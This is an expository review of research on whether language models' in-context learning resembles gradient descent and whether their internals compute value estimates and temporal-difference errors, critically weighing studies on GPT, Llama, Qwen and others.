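The evidence doesn't support the strongest version of this claim, that giving a language model examples in its prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning it on them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model's weights, usually by gradient descent, on a small set of examples. A weaker version is that the model fits a much smaller model to the examples during its forward pass, as the transformers trained on regression problems seem to do. Researchers have barely tested this in pretrained models, so it remains open.

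### Writing attention as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bold claim about two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Their argument starts from a linear layer that gradient descent has updated. Each training example adds the product of an error signal $e_i$ and the layer's input $x_i$ to the weights, so

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

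The sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values, the training inputs as keys and the new input $x$ as the query.

Dai and colleagues then run the argument in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the tokens of the examples, $x'_i$, from the tokens of the question, $X$. For an attention query $q$, the head computes

$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + \sum_i W_V x'_i\,(W_K x'_i)^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q.$$

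The matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ describes what the head does without examples (ZSL means zero-shot learning). The examples act like a change to that matrix. Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" and conclude that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

Attention to examples can be rewritten as a weight update, but the algebra doesn't prove that this update lowers a loss, since it holds for any weights, including random ones. In real training, the gradient of a loss determines each error signal, but nothing in an attention head forces $W_V x'_i$ to be an error signal.

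The points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ illustrate the gap. In this example, a head's keys are the inputs and its values are the targets multiplied by a constant. Before the update, the weight is 0 and the loss is 5.

| Constant | Weight after the update | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 80 |
| −0.1 | −1 | 11.25 |

All three heads perform a "weight update" in the sense of the algebra, and only the first one learns anything.

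We can always find some loss that the update reduces, but that loss may be unrelated to correct answers. If the head's values and keys are $v_i$ and $k_i$, one gradient step on $-\sum_i v_i^\top W k_i$ gives exactly $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$. This loss has no minimum, and we would have chosen it only because it produces the update we already had.

The derivation is also only approximate for real models. With softmax, attending to the examples reduces attention to the question's own tokens, so the first term also changes. After the first layer, the question's tokens carry information from the examples, so $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ no longer describes the model without the examples. Dai and colleagues present the derivation as a qualitative analysis and acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex.

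### Comparing examples in the prompt with fine-tuning

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues compared each model, given up to 32 examples in its prompt, with a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. They used six text-classification tasks, most of them about sentiment. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the same order as the prompt.

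| What they compared | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 86% | 89% | None |
| Direction in which each layer's attention output changed | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention weights on the question's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the examples' tokens by attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

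The second and third rows are cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The last row is a rank correlation.

The figures in the first row are high because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On the film-review task SST2, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning therefore corrected at least three quarters of the errors the model made without examples, and any method that accurate would also correct most of the errors that fine-tuning corrects. The measure ignores the questions that only in-context learning got right. On SST2 the two methods gave different answers to at least 19% of the questions, which is a lot for processes that are supposed to be equivalent.

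Dai and colleagues also designed a new kind of attention by analogy with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that averages recent gradients. It raised the average accuracy of a model with 350 million weights from 51.9% to 54.7%. This gain doesn't show that the analogy is correct, because a wrong analogy can still lead to a useful design. The new attention also makes the model favour recent tokens, which Dai and colleagues note was already known to help.

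### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found problems with the measures. The first problem is that Dai and colleagues rescaled each attention output vector to length 1 before calculating how it had changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose a layer's output without examples is $z$. The examples add a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds another, $r'$, both $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the two changes are

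$$\frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both contain $-z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 1/4. So two unrelated updates would score higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The measure of attention weights had a different flaw. It compared the weights themselves instead of their changes, so a model whose attention had hardly changed could score well. Comparing the changes lowered the average score from 0.435 to 0.267.

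Deutch and colleagues then applied the corrected measures to models that had never been trained. Such models can't learn in context, so any similarity must come from the architecture or from the measure. They also tested a hybrid that kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each word) and normalization layers but had random weights elsewhere. The averages over the five tasks they reported are:

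| Model | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings, otherwise random | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training makes no difference for attention outputs. For attention weights, the trained model has the highest average and does clearly better on two of the five tasks, so Deutch and colleagues' general claim that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones overstates those results.

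They call the baseline strong evidence against the claim, but it seems only to remove most of the evidence for it. A measure that can't distinguish a model that learns from one that doesn't can't support either side. They acknowledge that the measures also assume a match in every layer and so would miss a model that runs gradient descent in only some layers.

### Information flows the wrong way

Their other objection is that a single forward pass has no obvious way to give a layer all the information that ordinary fine-tuning uses to update it. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer depends on later layers as well as earlier ones, because the program works backwards from the final error. During a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

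Deutch and colleagues therefore proposed layer-causal gradient descent, which uses the model's own final output step to turn each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next word. It then calculates the error of that prediction and uses the error to update only that layer. This is possible because the middle layers of a language model often already contain a rough prediction.

The modified method resembled in-context learning more closely. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights, although both scores fell on the news-classification task. The scores are still low. Deutch and colleagues also warn that the method makes larger updates, which could explain part of the gain. They compared untrained models only with ordinary fine-tuning, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would also appear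 in an untrained model.

The toy constructions are compatible with the restriction on information flow, because each layer takes a gradient step on a small linear model and needs only the examples and their current residuals, which earlier layers provide. Deutch and colleagues likewise note that the toy results concern the gradient of a shallow function, which has a simple formula, while Dai and colleagues mean the gradient of the whole transformer. Panigrahi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can simulate the backward pass of a smaller transformer, but Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do so.

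### Tests on LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in Meta's early LLaMA-7B model. They used four classification tasks with one to eight examples, and fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. They included the single-matrix version to imitate gradient descent on a smaller model inside the transformer.

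They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on accuracy, on how many of the ten most probable next words the two methods shared, and on how similar the probabilities of the shared words were. In-context learning differed from every version of fine-tuning on all three measures. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the model's predictions less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. The gap was about the same in models from 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

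Fine-tuning also needed far more data. With eight examples it reached 42% on news topics and 49% on film reviews, and with 512 it reached 69% and 75%. Shen and colleagues describe the 512-example results as comparable to what in-context learning achieves with only a few examples. They suggest that a model with examples in its prompt may recognise the task and use what it already knows, rather than only fitting the examples.

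Their formal argument is that if in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Gradient descent on the average loss over all examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are often sensitive to order, so in-context learning can't be equivalent to this form of gradient descent.

This argument is valid, but it excludes only versions of gradient descent that use all the examples at once. Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on one example at a time, which makes the order matter. The argument also doesn't exclude every toy algorithm, because stacked gradient steps generally depend on the order too when each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in a language model.

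Shen and colleagues answered part of this by putting eight news examples in ten different orders and measuring how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used variants of gradient descent that process the examples in small groups. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes over the examples, and they found that sensitivity to order falls as training continues. The single pass that Dai and colleagues used would therefore be a closer test.

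These experiments are good evidence that prompting isn't the same as fine-tuning by the usual methods. They are less informative about the weaker claim that the forward pass fits a small model that exists only in the activations. Such a model need not match any particular value matrix, and fitting it would not have the same effect as training that matrix to predict words. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model.

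### How the toy experiments differ from language models

Shen and colleagues also object that the toy results were obtained under conditions that don't hold in real language models. Five of these conditions matter most here.

| Condition in toy work | Does it hold in a pretrained language model? | Can the toy result survive without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No, attention uses softmax | Partly: two softmax heads can approximate a gradient step |
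| Input and target in one token | No, an example is spread over many tokens | Yes, if an early layer copies them together |
| Training only on tasks with examples to learn from | No, training is mostly next-word prediction on natural text | Shown only for next-item prediction on synthetic sequences |
| Sparse weights set by hand | No, the measured weights are much denser | Yes, since dense weights can compute the same function |
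| One family of tasks | No, the same weights serve very many tasks | Unknown |

Not every toy experiment met every condition. Akyürek and colleagues, for instance, used standard softmax transformers.

We can infer little about a model's algorithm from the number of zeros in its key and query matrices, because multiplying both matrices by the same rotation leaves every attention score unchanged and can make half of their entries nonzero. This weakens the objection about sparse weights, which is that the hand-written matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA's token vectors, while LLaMA's own matrices have a far smaller share of zeros.

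Shen and colleagues also point out that the construction divides by the number of examples, which varies between prompts and so can't be encoded in fixed weights. Softmax could help because it computes an average without being given that number. In another test, they found that the language model GPT-J's ability to learn from examples stayed about the same over 70,000 training steps while its weights kept changing. This counts against any account that requires one exact set of weights, but many different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm.

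The training data is the more serious difference. In the toy experiments, the model could lower its loss only by working out a rule from the examples. A language model can also lower its loss by recognising a familiar kind of text. The experiments on task diversity showed that even small transformers may rely on recognition when trained on few enough tasks. Nobody knows whether ordinary text is above or below that threshold of task diversity, and the answer probably varies from task to task.

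### Giving language models the toy task

One way to narrow the gap is to give a pretrained model a regression problem written as text, as Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) did with 12 language models in *From Words to Numbers*. Each prompt listed 50 examples with numbered features and an output, and the model had to reply with only the output for a new case.

In one set of problems, only one of three inputs affected the output. The average errors were:

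| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Gradient boosting and random forests, standard methods that combine many decision trees, are at a disadvantage here because they don't assume a straight line. Still, Claude 3's result is striking because nobody had trained it specifically for this task. Language models also did well on nonlinear functions that Vacareanu and colleagues had invented to avoid familiar problems. On one of these, a straight line with waves added, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The language models struggled with functions generated by random neural networks.

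Because the study measured only accuracy, its results can't identify which algorithm the models used, but they can exclude some candidates. One gradient step from zero, even with the best fixed step size, would have an error of roughly 10 on the problems in the table, so Claude 3 used a much more accurate method. It also consistently beat nearest neighbours, which averages the outputs of the most similar examples. Many gradient steps, least squares and a method that first guesses which input matters all remain possible. The large difference between Claude 3 and GPT-4 makes it unlikely that there is a single answer for all language models.

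### Are they closer to nearest neighbours?

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared language models with simple classifiers on six text-classification tasks. For every question, they retrieved the most similar training examples and gave the same ones to three language models, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that stands in for gradient descent. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

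They conclude that in-context learning is slightly closer to nearest neighbours. The difference is small, and it isn't consistent. These are the averages over the six tasks, with 50 questions each, for two of the models:

| Model and number of examples | Agreement with nearest neighbours | Agreement with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
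| Llama 3.1 8B, 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

With 20 examples, Llama agreed more with logistic regression on five of the six tasks.

The comparison is also a poor test of the mechanism. The prompt contained only the nearest examples, so the nearest-neighbour classifier chose the most common label in the prompt. The logistic regression used word frequencies, while a neural network chose the neighbours by comparing the meanings of sentences, so the two classifiers differed in their inputs as well as their algorithms. Logistic regression is also defined by the loss it minimises, and gradient descent is only one way to minimise it, so a language model could match its answers without taking any gradient steps.

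The language models agreed more with the classifiers when a human annotator judged more of the examples relevant to the question. For GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours with 20 examples, this correlation was about 0.8 across the six tasks. When the examples were less relevant, the classifiers did worse but the language models often didn't. On film reviews with 10 examples, the two classifiers got 72% and 73% right, while the language models got at least 90%. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that when the examples are less relevant, the models rely on what they learned in training, which fits the idea of task recognition.

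Their results also show that similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar behaviour. When telling human writing from machine writing, GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour classifier both scored 58% with 20 examples, but their agreement was only 0.02, hardly better than chance. Agreement was high on news topics, but both were nearly 90% accurate there, and two classifiers that are usually right can't disagree very often.

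Some behavioural evidence points towards error-driven learning. According to Narnoli and Surdeanu, Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as happens with people. Gradient descent would produce this effect, because a surprising example causes a larger error. But a Bayesian learner also changes its beliefs more after surprising evidence, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

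### What researchers find inside

Researchers who look inside language models without testing for a particular learning algorithm have found two kinds of attention head that help with in-context learning. One is the induction head, which did the pair counting in the transformers trained on Markov chains. If a prompt contains "Mr Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr" appears.

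The other kind produces a function vector, which resembles the task vectors in those transformers. In 2023, Todd and colleagues and, in a separate paper, Hendel and colleagues proposed that language models condense the examples in a prompt into such a vector. If the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, for example, the vector would stand for something like "translate into French".

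*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disables induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors in turn, and concludes that the function-vector heads, rather than the induction heads, drive in-context learning. Most induction heads sit in the early and middle layers, and the function-vector heads sit slightly deeper. The two sets overlap little, but heads of one kind also tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other. Earlier tests that disabled induction heads may therefore also have disabled some function-vector heads.

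It is difficult to say what percentage of in-context learning either mechanism accounts for. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the Anthropic study that made the case for induction heads, warns that in-context learning isn't a sum of contributions from separate heads. If two heads can replace each other, removing either one has little effect unless the other is removed too, and then the effect is large. Removing most of the other heads even appeared to improve in-context learning, probably because the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction, which left more words for in-context learning to help with.

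A head can also behave like an induction head without being important to the model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this in models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. It removes the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly, and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads.

Neither mechanism settles the question about gradient descent. The computation of an induction head can sometimes be rewritten as a gradient step, as the Markov chain example showed. A function vector doesn't exclude gradient descent either, because a model that had fitted a rule to the examples would also have to store the result somewhere. The answer depends on how the vector gets its content. If the examples only select one of many abilities that the model already has, as in the Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, calling the process gradient descent adds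 nothing. Selection is the more natural explanation for translation or sentiment, which are very common in the training data. It works less well for the regression problems that Claude 3 solved, because the coefficients were available only in the prompt.

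## Do large language models compute value estimates and reward prediction errors?

Some language models contain signals that resemble value estimates and temporal-difference (TD) errors, which neuroscientists call reward prediction errors. When researchers disrupt these signals, the models do worse at their tasks. The studies so far have not tested whether changing an error changes a later value estimate as a TD update requires, so these results aren't yet evidence of TD learning.

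### How well do language models learn from rewards?

The simplest test is a bandit task. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt, which was tested in many designs, described the problem and listed the earlier choices and payouts, and the model chose the next button.

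In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button a few times and then never returned to it. A greedy algorithm, which tries each button once and then always chooses the one with the highest average reward so far, fails in the same way. If the best button gives no reward on its first try and another button does, the best button's average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the algorithm never returns to the best button. With these five buttons, that happens in about 35% of runs. Other models and prompts produced the opposite failure, in which the model kept choosing all the buttons about equally often.

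The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and summarized the number of tries and average payout for each button. It earned about as much as Thompson sampling. The same prompt without the summary failed. In a bandit, a button's average payout is its value estimate, so an outside program had computed the values for the model.

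*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports some progress. The models it tested were good at picking the best option from past results on small tasks, but got worse on moderately sized ones. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better than others of the same size but were often slow or expensive. Language models were also useful for suggesting a few promising options from a very large set. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so their failures don't establish what 2026 models can do.

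How well a model explores is also weak evidence about what it computes internally. The greedy algorithm keeps accurate averages but still fails to explore, and a model could explore well by following advice from its training text without computing any TD error.

### Llama and the two-step task

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They first gave it a simple game. In each episode, the model picks Left or Right, sees either an apple or an orange, then picks Left or Right again and receives points. The first choice earns no points itself, but it determines which rewards are available for the second.

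Q-learning handles this delay by giving each action $A$ in each state $S$ a value, and updating it with

$$\delta = R + \gamma \max_a Q(S', a) - Q(S, A), \qquad Q(S, A) \leftarrow Q(S, A) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

Suppose Left leads to the apple, Right then earns 9 points, and all values start at zero. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the first episode raises the value of Right at the apple to 0.9. In the second episode, Left produces an error of $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$, which raises its value to about 0.09. A short-sighted learner with a discount of zero would never assign Left any value.

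Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each. The researchers chose the actions at random in the first seven episodes, so the task did little to test Llama's ability to explore. The 70B model scored well above chance and often found the best sequence, while the 8B model stayed near chance.

Demircan and colleagues then measured how well several algorithms predicted Llama's choices. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, for which lower is better.

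| Algorithm | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Short-sighted Q-learning | 2,864 |
| Repeating earlier choices | 5,745 |

Q-learning's advantage over the short-sighted version was statistically reliable across the 100 games, but small for any one choice. If the scores cover exactly the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself in these games, Q-learning gave Llama's actual choice a typical probability of 55%, compared with 54% for the short-sighted version and 50% for pure guessing. Llama apparently took later rewards into account, but Q-learning left most of its behaviour unpredicted.

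A reviewer suggested a simpler rule, which is to remember the best episode so far and favour the action taken in the current state during that episode. This rule predicted Llama's choices less well than Q-learning did. It resembles the critic's explanation of algorithm distillation in Dark Room.

### A feature that follows the TD error

The researchers looked for TD errors inside Llama by training a separate sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each of the model's 80 blocks. They recorded the activations at the word "pick", just before each choice. The training data included games in which the rewards or the effects of the first choice changed halfway through, because these changes cause large TD errors.

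The feature that best matched the fitted Q-learner's TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when an unexpected reward or fruit appeared. Other features correlated with the Q-learner's values, and these correlations grew gradually over the blocks.

The researchers then set the TD feature in block 34 to zero before each choice and replaced the block's activations with the autoencoder's resulting reconstruction. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like a Q-learner's. Zeroing the block 34 feature that had the lowest correlation with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When they instead multiplied the TD feature by −10, features in later blocks matched the values and TD errors much less closely.

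These results show more than a correlation, because one feature out of thousands affected both Llama's choices and its later activations. It is harder to establish what that feature represents.

### Following another agent through a grid

In the next experiment, Llama received the records of 50 Q-learning agents moving through a 5 by 5 grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Its task was to predict each agent's next move, not to choose moves itself. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other step.

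Llama's predictions improved as the record grew. They were better with the real rewards than with random ones, so Llama wasn't just memorising sequences of moves. Reversing the sign of every reward hurt the predictions less than removing the rewards did. This would be odd if Llama learned from the rewards as a reinforcement learner does, because reversed rewards would teach it to avoid the goal. Llama may have used the rewards partly to identify where the goal was, since the goal is the only place with a different reward.

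Features in most blocks matched the values and TD errors of the agent that produced the record better than they matched those of a Q-learner trained on random rewards. The researchers zeroed four features, from four blocks, that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. This made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same blocks had almost no effect.

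A larger, 7-by-7 grid with a new starting position in every episode distinguished Q-learning from the look-up rule. Llama still learned to predict the agent, but the look-up rule stayed near chance because its best episode usually did not pass through the current square. Llama's features also matched Q-values better than the quantities the look-up rule would need. Demircan and colleagues take this as further evidence that Llama is doing TD learning.

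But a third strategy would also work on the larger grid. The prompt gives the agent's coordinates as text, so Llama could work out where the goal is and predict a move toward it. The small transformer that Fang and Rajan examined did this on its grid, even though it first had to infer the coordinates. This strategy predicts sensible moves from any starting position, and it could also produce features that correlate with Q-values, because values under a good policy fall with distance from the goal.

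### A graph without rewards

TD learning can also predict future states instead of future rewards. The successor representation is a table $M$ in which the entry $M(s, s')$ is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ from state $s$, with later visits counting for less. An agent can learn it with the error

$$\delta = \mathbf{1}_{s} + \gamma M(S', \cdot) - M(s, \cdot),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{s}$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current state.

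Demircan and colleagues looked for this representation with a hidden graph of 15 words, arranged in three groups of five with a few links between the groups. Each word had four neighbours. Llama had to predict the next word in a random walk on the graph, given the words so far. It averaged 24.3% accuracy. The best possible is 25%, because the walk picks one of four neighbours at random.

Llama's representations of the words gradually became arranged by group from block to block. A linear classifier could also identify the words that linked one group to another, although next-word prediction doesn't need that information. The researchers compared the features with the successor representation and with an alternative that only counts transitions.

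| Quantity | Highest correlation with Llama's features |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Table of transition probabilities | 0.49 |
| TD error for the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise at the next word, given the transition table | 0.18 |

Zeroing the best TD feature, in block 64, reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and disturbed the arrangement of words in the next block.

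The successor representation doesn't have to come from TD learning, however. If $T$ is the table of transition probabilities, then

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \gamma^3 T^3 + \dots$$

A network could approximate $M$ without computing an error, by counting transitions and then averaging over neighbours layer after layer. The gap between 0.60 and 0.18 looks more specific to TD, but the TD error contains the marker $\mathbf{1}_{s}$, so a feature that only identifies the current word could correlate somewhat with the error.

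### Structure or copying?

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the graph task, to study a dispute over whether language models infer the whole graph or only copy transitions they have seen. According to the paper, Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B come to mirror the layout of such a graph. Arditi replied in 2026 that copying by induction heads fully explains the improvement in prediction.

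Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on two graphs, a 4 by 4 grid and a ring of 16 words, in one prompt. They expected a model that only copies to blend the two graphs, and a model that infers structure to keep them apart. When both graphs used the same words in equal proportion, the researchers could recover each layout from a different set of directions in the activations.

They also found that the model needed more context to commit to the grid than to the ring. They explain this as a preference for simpler structures, because the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16. But they compared only two graphs, so the fitted preference is just another way of describing the difference in context needed. The graphs also differ in other ways that could explain it.

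To test for causation, the researchers took two prompts that ended on the same word, one from each graph. They copied the last word's activations from the grid prompt into the run on the ring prompt, one layer at a time. They scored the change in the model's preference between the graphs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch).

| Layer | Switch in preference | Score for grid neighbours never linked in the ring prompt |
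|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

The near-complete switch at layer 30 is expected, because the model has only 32 layers and has almost settled its prediction by then. The last column is meant to rule out the copying of observed transitions, but it excludes only those from the ring prompt. The copied activations came from the grid prompt, where the model could have seen and counted the remaining transitions.

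The steering experiment is harder to explain this way. Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on grid and ring prompts, then added five times that difference to the activations on new ring prompts. This produced 45% of a full switch, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and about zero for a vector computed from shuffled labels. So Llama 3.1 8B seems to carry a general signal for which graph the prompt is based on. The same signal had much less effect on particular links that the prompt had not shown. They conclude that inference and copying work together.

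Their study didn't test for TD learning, and it used a smaller Llama than the one in the TD experiments. Still, it weakens the graph result as evidence for TD. If a model can represent a graph's overall structure by combining copied transitions with some other form of inference, we can't tell from a layout resembling the successor representation which process produced it. Demircan and colleagues leave open whether induction heads could give rise to their TD-like features.

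### How strong is the evidence for TD errors in Llama?

The reported features are the best matches from a large search. Each autoencoder for the two-step task had 16,384 features, but only a few dozen per block varied during the task, which leaves perhaps one or two thousand candidates over the 80 blocks. The researchers also averaged their Q-learner's TD errors over the last four transitions, and they chose four partly because it matched Llama's activations well. Reporting the best matches and choosing the average this way probably both make the correlation of 0.58 somewhat too high.

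Chance alone would hardly produce a correlation that large from thousands of records. It is more likely that the feature represents something related to the TD error. A straight-line relationship with the TD error accounts for only about a third of the feature's variation, which leaves room for several alternatives. They are easiest to tell apart when expectations and rewards vary separately, as with these payouts at the end of an episode:

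| Expected points | Received points | TD error | Size of the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

If the expectation always stayed at 6, the reward and the TD error would be perfectly correlated, so a feature for the latest reward would look like a feature for the TD error. The games in which rewards changed halfway help to distinguish them, because they alter both quantities. But the short-sighted error and the full TD error can be distinguished only at the first choice of each episode, because they are identical at the second, where no further state follows.

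The autoencoders were also specific to each task, as the researchers acknowledge. Unlike an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, one trained only on this game has little to represent except the fruit, the recent rewards and the stage of the game, so it is likely to produce a feature that changes when rewards do. The evidence would be much stronger if the same feature appeared in a general autoencoder and responded to reward prediction errors in several unrelated tasks.

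The control features may make the interventions look more specific than they are. A feature with almost no correlation to the TD error may have little to do with the game, so removing it would be harmless under nearly any explanation of the results. A better control would be as active as the TD features and as useful for predicting the next choice, but would correlate with the current fruit or the last reward instead of the TD error.

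The comparison also included few rival algorithms. Q-learning beat a short-sighted learner, a repeater and the look-up rule. None of these plans ahead from remembered transitions or uses the Monte Carlo method, which credits both choices directly with the final points. In a deterministic game with only four possible sequences, Q-learning, planning and Monte Carlo all soon favour the same actions, but they differ in how quickly the first choice gains value. In the apple example, Monte Carlo would raise the value of Left to about 0.9 after one episode, whereas TD leaves it at zero until the second.

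Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B and found similar correlations, which suggests that the features are not specific to Llama. But neither model learned the two-step task as well as Llama did. If TD-like features are about as clear in models that learn less from the rewards, having them isn't enough for learning.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

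Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use the same terms differently. They study language models solving problems, mostly in mathematics, and define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will reach the correct result. The TD error is the change in that probability from one paragraph to the next. If a paragraph raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.8, the TD error is 0.5 (with no discounting).

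| | Llama's games | Solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reward appears | As text in the prompt | Outside the model, when a program checks the answer |
| What "value" means | Points to expect from an action | Chance that the model's own answer will be right |
| What the model could learn from the error | Which action to take next time | Nothing within the task, since no reward comes before the end |

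A neuron here is one number in the vector that a layer passes on. To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict success from those vectors. They used TD learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then kept only the inputs with the largest weights. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of its inputs as with all of them, and they call the inputs they kept value neurons.

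This procedure uses TD to train the probe, which is separate from the language model. It shows that the model's activations contain information about likely success, but not that the model learned this information through TD.

The probe's predictions before the model starts its answer are also only modestly accurate. Their score is how often the probe ranks a question the model will answer correctly above one it won't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67, even with the number of neurons chosen to give the best result. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons. By the end of the answer, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

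The researchers also looked for dopamine neurons, named after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. To get a TD error for each paragraph of the model's answer, they estimated the chance of success at the end of every paragraph by having the model complete the answer several times from there. They then trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changed that chance, using only paragraphs that changed it by more than 0.3. Again, a small share of the probe's inputs was enough. One neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made an error.

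Using the second probe to choose reasoning steps improved accuracy. When the model wrote four versions of each next step and the probe was used to pick one, accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, averaged 72.3% over three models. Picking at random gave 66.1%, and asking the model how likely each version was to be correct gave 67.3%. The probe can therefore help distinguish good steps from bad ones, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal to choose its next step, since an outside program made the selection.

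### What happens when researchers remove the value neurons?

Xu and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that its developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. They set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, and tested four layers this way, one at a time. The model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four tests.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any of the four layers |
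|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | – |
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Neurons a probe uses to predict the next token | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons with large weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 65.8% | 48.2% |

This is a large effect for so few neurons, and the controls are stronger than a random comparison alone. The Wanda result shows that at least one layer was also sensitive to neurons chosen without reference to reward.

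The researchers checked whether the damage was specific by zeroing the value neurons of layer 2 and testing the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. It changed much less on two sets of factual questions, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

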